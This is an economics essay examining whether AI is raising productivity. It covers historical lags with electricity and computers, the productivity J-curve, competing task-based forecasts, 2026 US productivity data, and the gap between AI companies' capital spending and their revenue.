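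That matters because H stands for useful checking, and skipping a check does not increase it. If AI reviewers catch what human reviewers would have caught, the company did widen its bottleneck. If they miss more, it postponed some of the work until the faults appear. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a CodeRabbit comparison of 470 pull requests, in which those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people alone. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits from such a finding. If the finding is even roughly right, AI-written code needs more checking than human code.

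A better test would follow completed issues or releases at many firms before and after they automate review. Chen and Stratton have suitable data, but most of it predates widespread automated review. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* covered 400 companies between May and July 2025 and found that three quarters had tried at most one AI review tool in the previous three months. Only 8 percent of the companies using such tools had moved beyond experimenting.

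Even if review and release were fully automatic, the last stage would still depend on people deciding what to use. The number of new Apple apps had already about doubled by April 2026 without a visible rise in total use. If the cause is poor quality, better AI could fix it, but if people have no more time for new apps, neither faster production nor better software will raise total use.

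## Why firm and national productivity figures lag

Apps and updates that nobody uses add little to a company's sales, so some of the gain from AI never appears in its accounts. Some of the gain may also appear late. Electric motors and computers were both visibly in use for decades before they raised national productivity.

### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fortune (2026) reports that companies had invested heavily in information technology since the 1970s without becoming noticeably more efficient. Personal computers were already common in offices between 1987 and 1995, yet US productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

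Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors and eight years after Solow's remark. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) links the surge to the spread of computers and the internet. Economists recognized it only when it was well under way, partly because the first figures showed it less clearly than today's revised ones.

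Electricity took about 40 years from the first generating stations to speed up productivity growth in manufacturing. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, described this history in a 1990 paper to persuade other economists that computers might follow the same path. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet around 1900 only 3 percent of US homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, as Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* reports. Motors did not supply half of that power until about 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing then sped up by five percentage points in the 1920s.

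Electric motors were slow to raise productivity because factories were laid out for steam. A steam engine drove a whole production line through shafts and belts, and owners at first used electric motors in much the same way, with one motor for a group of machines. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how the gains followed the switch to "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and few owners wanted to replace a factory that still worked.

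Economists still discuss the delays of both technologies because both eventually succeeded. These two cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a promised gain arrives late and how often it never arrives.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how reorganizing around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology has to redesign jobs, train people and change its procedures. This work is an investment, because the firm pays for it now and benefits for years. Statisticians count machines, buildings and software as investment, but they treat most reorganization and training as an ordinary cost that produces nothing. Measured productivity therefore falls, or grows too slowly, while firms are investing. Later it grows too fast, because the better organization raises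 output but statisticians don't count it as an input. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

Suppose a firm produces goods worth $100 per hour of work. In the second year, its staff spend a tenth of their time on reorganization. The reorganization is worth as much as the goods they would have made in that time. In the third year, they return to production full time, and the new organization lets them make 12 percent more than in the first year.

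| Value per hour worked | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $100 | $90 | $112 |
| Reorganization | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Measured productivity (goods only) | $100 | $90 | $112 |
| Productivity with reorganization included | $100 | $100 | $112 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the second year, although people produce as much value as before. It then rises by 24 percent in the third year, twice the true increase. Total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, is also wrong in the third year because it counts the whole extra $12 as greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on the previous year's investment.

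The first phase can last a long time in a real economy, because firms keep investing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017, with software as an important cause. They found a small but growing effect from AI in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

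Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures don't prove that AI is useless, but a technology that never raises productivity can produce the same early dip. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made this point in a note quoted in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), where he allowed that AI might have a J-curve but added, "Maybe not."

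Nobody regularly collects data on how much time firms spend on reorganization, but the Harvard economist Jason Furman offers a rough picture in an interview reported by 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thinks some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now. In his view, most firms have not yet used AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and gained a great deal. If he is right, large gains at a few firms could coexist with almost no change in average productivity.

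### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists can also forecast the national gain from the tasks that AI performs. The best-known attempt is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its basic formula is

aggregate gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.1 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out Acemoglu's inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of the economy, and firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That gives a share of 4.6 percent. On these tasks AI saves 27 percent of labor costs, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the value produced, so the average saving is 14.4 percent. The result is

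4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. MIT Sloan reports his estimate for total output as a gain of about 1 percent over the same period.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. The table starts from his inputs and replaces them with theirs.

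| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| AI can affect 60% of the economy instead of 20% | 2.0% |
| Firms can profitably automate 50% of affected tasks instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| AI saves 40% of labor costs instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| All three changes, and a labor share of 57% | 6.8% |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, three moderately more optimistic assumptions together give a very different forecast, though no single one produces most of the difference. In a 2026 paper hosted on Anthropic's website, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used similar inputs for three scenarios and got gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over only six years. The scenario with the highest gain assumes that AI can affect half of all tasks, that firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where they could, and that it more than doubles productivity each time.

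Productivity growth depends on how much AI saves on each task as well as how many tasks it can do. If AI affected every task in the economy but saved only 27 percent of labor costs, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 14.4 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. That would be very large by historical standards, but not the explosive growth that some people in the AI industry expect. Faster growth would require AI to do the work much more cheaply or to create gains that the formula leaves out.

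The formula's most important omissions are new products and faster research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, notes that AI already seems to be speeding up research and development, which could raise productivity further. The formula may also overstate gains, because it assumes that time saved on a task becomes useful output, and in software much of the extra work seems to get stuck in code review. The 0.66 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much AI from 2023 and 2024 could raise productivity through existing tasks, but a poor forecast for models whose time horizon has since reached a working week.

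### What firms and payroll records show

Surveys disagree even on how many firms use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the central banks of Britain and Germany, and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of the businesses used AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, uses a Census Bureau survey to put the share of US firms at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Most US firms are very small, and businesses with a chief financial officer are not typical of them, which probably explains much of the difference.

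In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported higher productivity and expected further gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. METR's programmers had made a similar mistake about their own speed. For the executives, part of the gap could also be a delay, if they notice better work before it raises revenue.

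The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand and less from cost cutting, so they are harder to find in the statistics. A statistician can easily see that a firm made the same product in fewer hours, but has more trouble valuing a better product.

Payroll records don't depend on workers' perceptions. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and working hours. The first version of their study covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation, including accounting, software development and customer support. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025).

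*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the update, follows workers until two years after ChatGPT's launch and rules out effects larger than 2 percent. By then, most employers in the exposed occupations had started to promote or provide chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Workers also had new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. Some chatbot users had moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to change average pay.

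This is strong evidence against a large early effect on Danish pay, but weaker evidence against one on productivity. An accountant who finishes more work in the same hours for the same salary is more productive, but neither payroll measure changes. The two-year period also ended in late 2024, before most firms had access to capable agents.

Averages can also hide effects on particular groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on people early in their careers, but describe the overall labor market effect as small and mixed.

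### US productivity in 2026

US output per hour grew at annual rates of 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew 3.6 percent in the third quarter, against a forecast of 2.8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), which puts second-quarter growth at 2.1 percent rather than 1.4. Quarterly growth varies too much to reveal the effect of AI, so longer periods are a better guide.

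| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the slow decade before, but no faster than its average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to causes other than generative AI because part of it came before the technology was widely used.

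In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued that the gains from AI had become visible. Ma reports that he based this on government figures that had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing at a rate of 3.7 percent at the end of the year. More output from so few additional workers implied that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from investment into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March and now also sees signs of AI in the national figures.

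Later data weakened this case. By September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the business sector at 2.2 percent for 2025, below the 3.0 percent of 2024, when fewer people used AI at work. Business output in the last quarter of 2025 grew at a rate of only 1.5 percent.

Fewer hours can also raise output per hour without any new technology. CSIS argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then gradually let their workforces shrink. Consistent with this, hours growth later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. CSIS also tested six measures of how exposed an industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries reduced hours or became more productive. The industry data end in 2024, so they don't rule out an effect from the much better models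 that followed.

Other changes in the workforce could have a similar effect. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to stricter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is below average in these industries, so the national average rises when they shrink, even if nobody works more efficiently. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) quotes economists who also stress slow growth in hours. One of them thinks productivity might grow faster still if more people changed jobs, because people who switch often move to work that suits them better.

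The skeptics' best evidence is total factor productivity, which extra equipment alone does not raise. CSIS reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity grew by 0.07 percent. The Fed's measure also removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. So far, the extra output per hour seems to come from more equipment and more intensive use of it.

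The San Francisco Fed finds some grounds for optimism in the same divergence. Its economists model the economy as alternating between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimate the chance that a high-growth period has begun. At the end of 2025, that chance was about 57 percent based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. Using data only up to 1997, the model's estimates for the computer boom were similarly inconclusive, and output per hour again gave the higher estimate.

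CSIS rejects the comparison because output growth rose in the 1990s, from about 3 to 5 percent a year, while hours kept rising. Since 2022, output has grown at about the same pace as before, and hours have hardly grown. The objection is a good one because the model uses only productivity data and can't distinguish a boom in output from a shortage of new workers. CSIS slightly overstates its case by describing hours as falling, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a rise of 0.2 percent over the year to mid-2026.

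The clearest sign of AI's effect on productivity comes from the industries that adopted it first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in this sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. But even a large gain there would be hard to see in national figures. If a sector produces 6 percent of the country's output and AI adds five percentage points to its productivity growth, national growth rises by 0.3 points, less than half the difference between the two published figures for the second quarter of 2026.

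Furman similarly estimates that AI may have added only about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour rose by about 14 percent in that time, so AI would account for roughly one thirtieth of the increase. He still expects annual growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he saw no "AI miracle" in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and that total factor productivity had since fallen.

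Governments have to act on these figures before economists agree. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. CSIS calculates that if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, the government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it now expects.

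### Whether AI has to spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that delays like these are normal and that AI will face them too. In their account, better AI methods have to become useful products, people have to adopt those products, and organizations then have to change how they work. Each step can only happen so fast. Hospitals and other organizations where mistakes are dangerous also have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously. A rapid improvement in models could therefore take decades to change the economy. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) also stressed that adoption is uneven and said that much depends on what else a firm invests in.

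The opposing argument is that software spreads faster than machinery. An electric motor needed a power line and often a new factory, but a firm can start using an AI agent within minutes on computers it already owns. Improvements to the agent reach every customer at once. Unlike an electric motor, an agent might also do some of the reorganization itself, for instance by connecting old databases or rewriting software built for a different way of working.

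Data on first use support this reply. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power almost 20 years after the first generating stations, while 18 percent of US firms used AI about three years after ChatGPT's launch. Gowder reports that more than 20 percent of firms expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled in seven months.

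But the figure for motors is a share of all factory power, while the figure for AI is a share of firms, including those where one person occasionally uses a chatbot. A fair comparison would need the share of all work that people do with AI, which is surely much lower. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, much as many physicians took up AI scribes but used them for few of their notes. AI has reached firms much faster than electricity did, but its use within them is still limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

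Whether agents can shorten the second stage is still unclear. Brynjolfsson has found a few firms that automate whole processes with agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. Such firms should soon become common if agents remove the need for slow reorganization. If such firms remain rare while simple use keeps spreading, the delay lies in the organizations, and better models alone will not remove it. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes tracking a range of indicators to see when AI's effects move beyond investment, and finds limited signs of a broad change so far.

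Generative AI is also still very new compared with the two precedents. David compared computers and electricity at about 20 years after their breakthroughs, and ChatGPT turned four in November 2026. Even if AI went from first use to visible national gains four times as fast as computers and electricity did, those gains would not appear until about 2029 to 2032.

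## AI revenue against capital spending

Technology companies were paying for AI long before productivity figures could confirm that it works. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for a Brookings Institution conference, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first full year in which these companies spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. Using quarterly figures, the New York Fed's *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) dates this change to the third quarter of 2025. AI developers' revenue is growing even faster than this spending, but from a much lower level.

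### Estimates of the gap

The most widely quoted estimate is from *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, by the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026). They calculate that six companies (the same five and SpaceX) have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. The difference is a little over $900 billion, which they round to a trillion.

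The companies bought much of the equipment recently, and it should keep earning money for years, so this difference is not a loss. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue from the equipment over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. In the next year they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, about three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue.

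Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade. Bernstein and Cummings claim this only for the next year. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000.

Peck also describes a September 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs found that the large cloud companies' AI revenue was still too low to cover their capital spending. The bank was more optimistic than the Stanford economists that the investment would eventually pay off. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) summarizes a worldwide forecast that the research firm Gartner published in October. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports a similar forecast by the consulting firm Bain.

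| Analysis | Whose spending | Amount | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | Six companies | $1.2 trillion since 2024 | $277 billion so far; $2.4 trillion needed over the next six years |
| Gartner | AI providers worldwide | $7.5 trillion, 2025 to 2030 | $8.5 trillion needed through 2030; at most $3.6 trillion forecast |
| Bain | AI infrastructure | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | More than $6 trillion a year needed |
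| Van Nieuwerburgh | All owners of AI data centers in the United States | $10.3 trillion, 2025 to 2032 | Not estimated |

### Why the totals differ

Some of the spending does not appear in the accounts of the companies that use the equipment. For example, Meta leases its Hyperion data center from a separate company that holds about $30 billion of assets and owes $27 billion, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work. The debt is not on Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh counts such projects regardless of who owns them, while adding up company accounts can miss them. Company accounts also include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The Federal Reserve warns that every source of data on AI investment has problems of this kind.

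The analyses also count different revenue, which makes their forecasts look much further apart than they are. When a law firm buys an AI product, the software company that sells it pays part of the price to an AI developer, which pays part of its share to a cloud company for computing power. Bain's $6 trillion covers the whole market for AI services. Gartner counts only what reaches the data centers, which it puts at no more than 30 percent of AI revenue. At that share, Bain's $6 trillion would bring data center owners at most $1.8 trillion a year, not far above the $1.5 trillion they would be spending.

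Gartner forecasts total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion "by 2030", which probably means revenue in 2030 alone. If it were a cumulative total, the data centers' 30 percent share would be only $1.3 trillion, far below Gartner's own $3.6 trillion.

The choice of years matters just as much, because any cutoff while spending is still growing makes the shortfall look larger than it will finally be. Gartner expects yearly spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, but equipment bought that year will have earned almost nothing when the forecast ends. Gartner also requires a return of 12 percent, which it expects data center owners to reach no earlier than the end of 2032. Part of its $4.9 trillion gap therefore reflects delayed returns, and the forecast does not separate that part from permanent losses.

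Long-term forecasts also change a lot from one version to the next. Van Nieuwerburgh earlier estimated that AI infrastructure would take up 2.8 percent of US output a year, according to Columbia Business School. His September draft raised that to 3.63 percent, or $10.3 trillion in total. By October he had lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Such totals depend heavily on how many of the planned data centers companies build.

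### What the equipment has to earn

A short calculation gives a sense of the revenue that AI equipment needs:

yearly revenue needed = (cost of equipment ÷ years of use) ÷ margin

Margin here means the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation, the equipment's yearly loss in value. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, it loses $200 billion in value a year. At a 50 percent margin, its owners need $400 billion in revenue each year to recover what they paid. The table shows how this figure changes with the equipment's lifespan and the margin.

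| Years of use | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,111 billion | $667 billion | $476 billion |
| 5 | $667 billion | $400 billion | $286 billion |
| 8 | $417 billion | $250 billion | $179 billion |

The estimated revenue needed to cover AI capital spending varies by a factor of six depending on the assumptions, and nobody yet knows which assumptions are right. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology firms expect AI chips to earn money for five to six years. If better chips make the old ones uncompetitive after three years instead of five, the annual revenue needed rises by two thirds. Price competition also raises the revenue needed, because it lowers the margin.

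Some parts of a data center last longer. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost, and buildings and power supply the rest. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20 (an assumed figure), a $1 trillion investment loses $150 billion in value a year, and the revenue needed at a 50 percent margin falls from $400 billion to $300 billion.

However, investors also want a return, and recovering the outlay gives them none. The level yearly payment that repays a sum C over n years with a return r is

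C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Recovering $1 trillion over five years at Gartner's 12 percent annual rate requires $277 billion a year. At a 50 percent margin, that takes $555 billion in yearly revenue, compared with $400 billion to recover the $1 trillion without a return.

For the six companies' $1.2 trillion in spending, the simple calculation gives $480 billion a year, and the version with a 12 percent return gives $666 billion. The second figure is near the middle of Bernstein and Cummings's range for next year. They estimate this year's AI revenue at around $180 billion, so it would have to rise to more than two and a half times that just to recover the spending in time.

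These figures cover only equipment the companies have already bought, and the revenue they need is still rising as they buy more. If they kept spending $800 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, depreciation would also reach $800 billion a year, and they would need $1.6 trillion in annual revenue at the same margin.

### How fast revenue is growing

Anthropic's sales are the best documented, because the company had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the quarterly figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI, which is still privately owned, told investors in November that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier,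 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's earlier figures in the table are calculated from these growth rates and an 18 percent rise in the second quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
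| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The two companies' combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times what it was a year earlier. The total is approximate because the companies have calculated revenue differently in the past.

Peck gives two older figures for Anthropic that can be checked against the filing. The first is revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, which Reuters reported after seeing a draft of the prospectus. Revenue was about $1.2 billion in the first half of that year and $1.4 billion in the third quarter, which leaves about $2 billion for the fourth, an amount that fits well between the quarters before and after it. Peck also writes that the company's run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Recorded revenue that quarter was only $46 billion at an annual rate, compared with $68 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic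 more likely passed $65 billion during the summer, after the second quarter had ended.

Bernstein and Cummings require the cloud companies' AI revenue to at least triple in a year, which means growing by 32 percent every quarter. The upper end of their range requires 46 percent a quarter. Anthropic grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, so such rates are possible, at least for one company starting from a smaller base.

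But growth was already slowing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Its run rate of $81 billion at the end of October implies growth of roughly 30 percent a quarter since the summer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which names no source, reports that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and was nearly 20 percent below its projections for the quarter. Two flat months can be an accident of timing, but if revenue stayed flat for a year, it would fall far short of what is needed to pay for the data centers.

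The companies' profits depend heavily on what they pay for computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The main causes were $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than under long contracts, and $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations. OpenAI is further from profit, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд* ("OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion"). It spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

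### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices are falling unusually fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A company with flat revenue could therefore be selling 13 times as much work of last year's quality. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew 12-fold. If its customers had bought only work of a fixed quality, and the price of that work had fallen 13-fold, they would have received about 160 times as much.

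They did not, because most customers move to newer models, which can do more and cost more than today's equivalent of an old model. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. The 13-fold fall is real for someone with a fixed task, such as sorting customer emails, but it is a poor guide to what the average customer pays. The true growth in useful work lies somewhere between the growth in revenue and the 160-fold figure, and nobody has measured it well.

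Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* ("OpenAI's third-quarter revenue expected to grow 50 percent to $10 billion"; 杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve users. When AI saves a free user an hour, subscription revenue does not increase.

Paying customers also keep part of the benefit. If a company pays $1,000 for an AI agent that does $5,000 worth of work, only the $1,000 counts as revenue. Competition between AI developers pushes prices toward the cost of running the models, so customers keep more of the benefit.

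Revenue can overstate the benefit too. A customer may pay for an experiment that fails or, like the programmers in METR's first trial, mistakenly believe that a tool saves time. Revenue measures what customers expect to gain, and their expectations are usually better informed when they renew a contract than when they first sign one. Anthropic's "net revenue retention" is therefore more informative than its total sales, because it compares what the same customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Rijo reports that it was about 900 percent in September 2026, so customers from a year before were paying about nine times as much. Some of that increase may still be experimentation, but customers who had tried AI and found it useless would be unlikely to spend so much more on it.

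A few large customers can also make revenue a less reliable measure of how useful AI is. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them switched to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue would fall even though AI would be just as useful as before.

Finally, some of the money circulates within the industry. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* describes circular deals, in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips. The cloud company and the chip maker each record $10 billion in revenue, although no user has paid anything. The investment firm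 PIMCO warns that suppliers and large customers increasingly create demand through arrangements such as prepayments, and that this does not guarantee future demand.

Bernstein and Cummings count revenue as circular if it comes from a company in which the seller owns a stake. Without this circular revenue, the cloud companies' future revenue would have to grow even more. AI developers' revenue from outside customers is a better measure of demand than the sales of cloud companies or chip makers, because it is closer to the people who use the product. But adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' is wrong, because the same dollar can appear in several companies' accounts. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing power.

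### Bad investments in a useful technology

Bernstein and Cummings claim that investors will lose money on AI, but not that AI is weak. People who call AI a bubble often claim both. Cummings told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars in profits from AI eventually, but too late to justify the present spending. One of their examples is the electrification of factories, which took decades to pay off.

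A hypothetical example shows how investors can lose money on a technology that works. Two companies each spend $100 billion on data centers that last five years. At a 50 percent margin, each needs $40 billion in yearly revenue to recover that spending, or $80 billion together. Customers would pay up to $100 billion a year for the work, so either company could make a large profit if it were the only seller. But competition lowers prices, and their combined revenue is only $50 billion a year. Their investors lose money, while customers pay half of what the work is worth to them.

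Something similar has happened in earlier booms. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s among the periods when investors put too much money into a technology that changed the economy, and prices then fell. British trains kept running after railway shares collapsed. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone then needed, and several went bankrupt, but the cable later carried a much larger internet. Investors' losses were a poor guide to how useful railways and the internet would be.

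These precedents show only that investors' losses are weak evidence about whether a technology is useful. They can't show that AI will be as important as railways, because historians remember railways and the internet for having succeeded, and investors have also lost money on technologies that never worked.

According to 许, the AI boom is larger than any of the earlier American booms in average yearly investment as a share of national output, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates.

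| Boom in the United States | Share of output per year |
|---|---|
| AI data centers, 2025 to 2032 (projected) | 3.6% |
| Railroads, 1870 to 1890 | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways, 1950s | About 1.1% |
| Internet and fiber-optic cable | About 1.1% |
| Canals | About 0.7% |
| Electrification | About 0.5% |

Delays are also more expensive for AI than they were for railways. A railway line built ten years too early could still carry trains when customers came, if necessary under a new owner, but an AI chip bought ten years too early will probably be worthless by then. The buildings and power lines would remain after a crash, but they account for only about a third of the cost. AI investors can therefore lose most of their money if their timing is wrong by just a few years, even if they are right about the technology.

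The two claims need different evidence. If AI were weak, customers would probably cut back after trying it, even as prices fell. The retention figure suggests the opposite, at least for Anthropic's customers. Judging the investment requires knowing how long the chips last, how far competition will lower margins and which companies will receive the revenue. PIMCO stresses the last of these, because AI could make businesses much more productive without enriching the companies that borrowed to build the data centers.

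Some people treat the spending itself as evidence that AI will become much more capable. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter ask what the five largest technology firms must expect for their investment to make sense. In their model, the planned spending fits a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They note that the firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits do not grow in line with the investment. This is a useful way to turn spending into a forecast, but it relies on the judgment of the people who approved the spending, and they could be wrong, as railway directors were in the 1840s when they expected large profits.

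### What a funding collapse would do to AI progress

The AI boom showed no sign of collapse in November 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares opened 34 percent above the offering price. But the boom has come to depend on outside money, so it could slow quickly if investors lose confidence.

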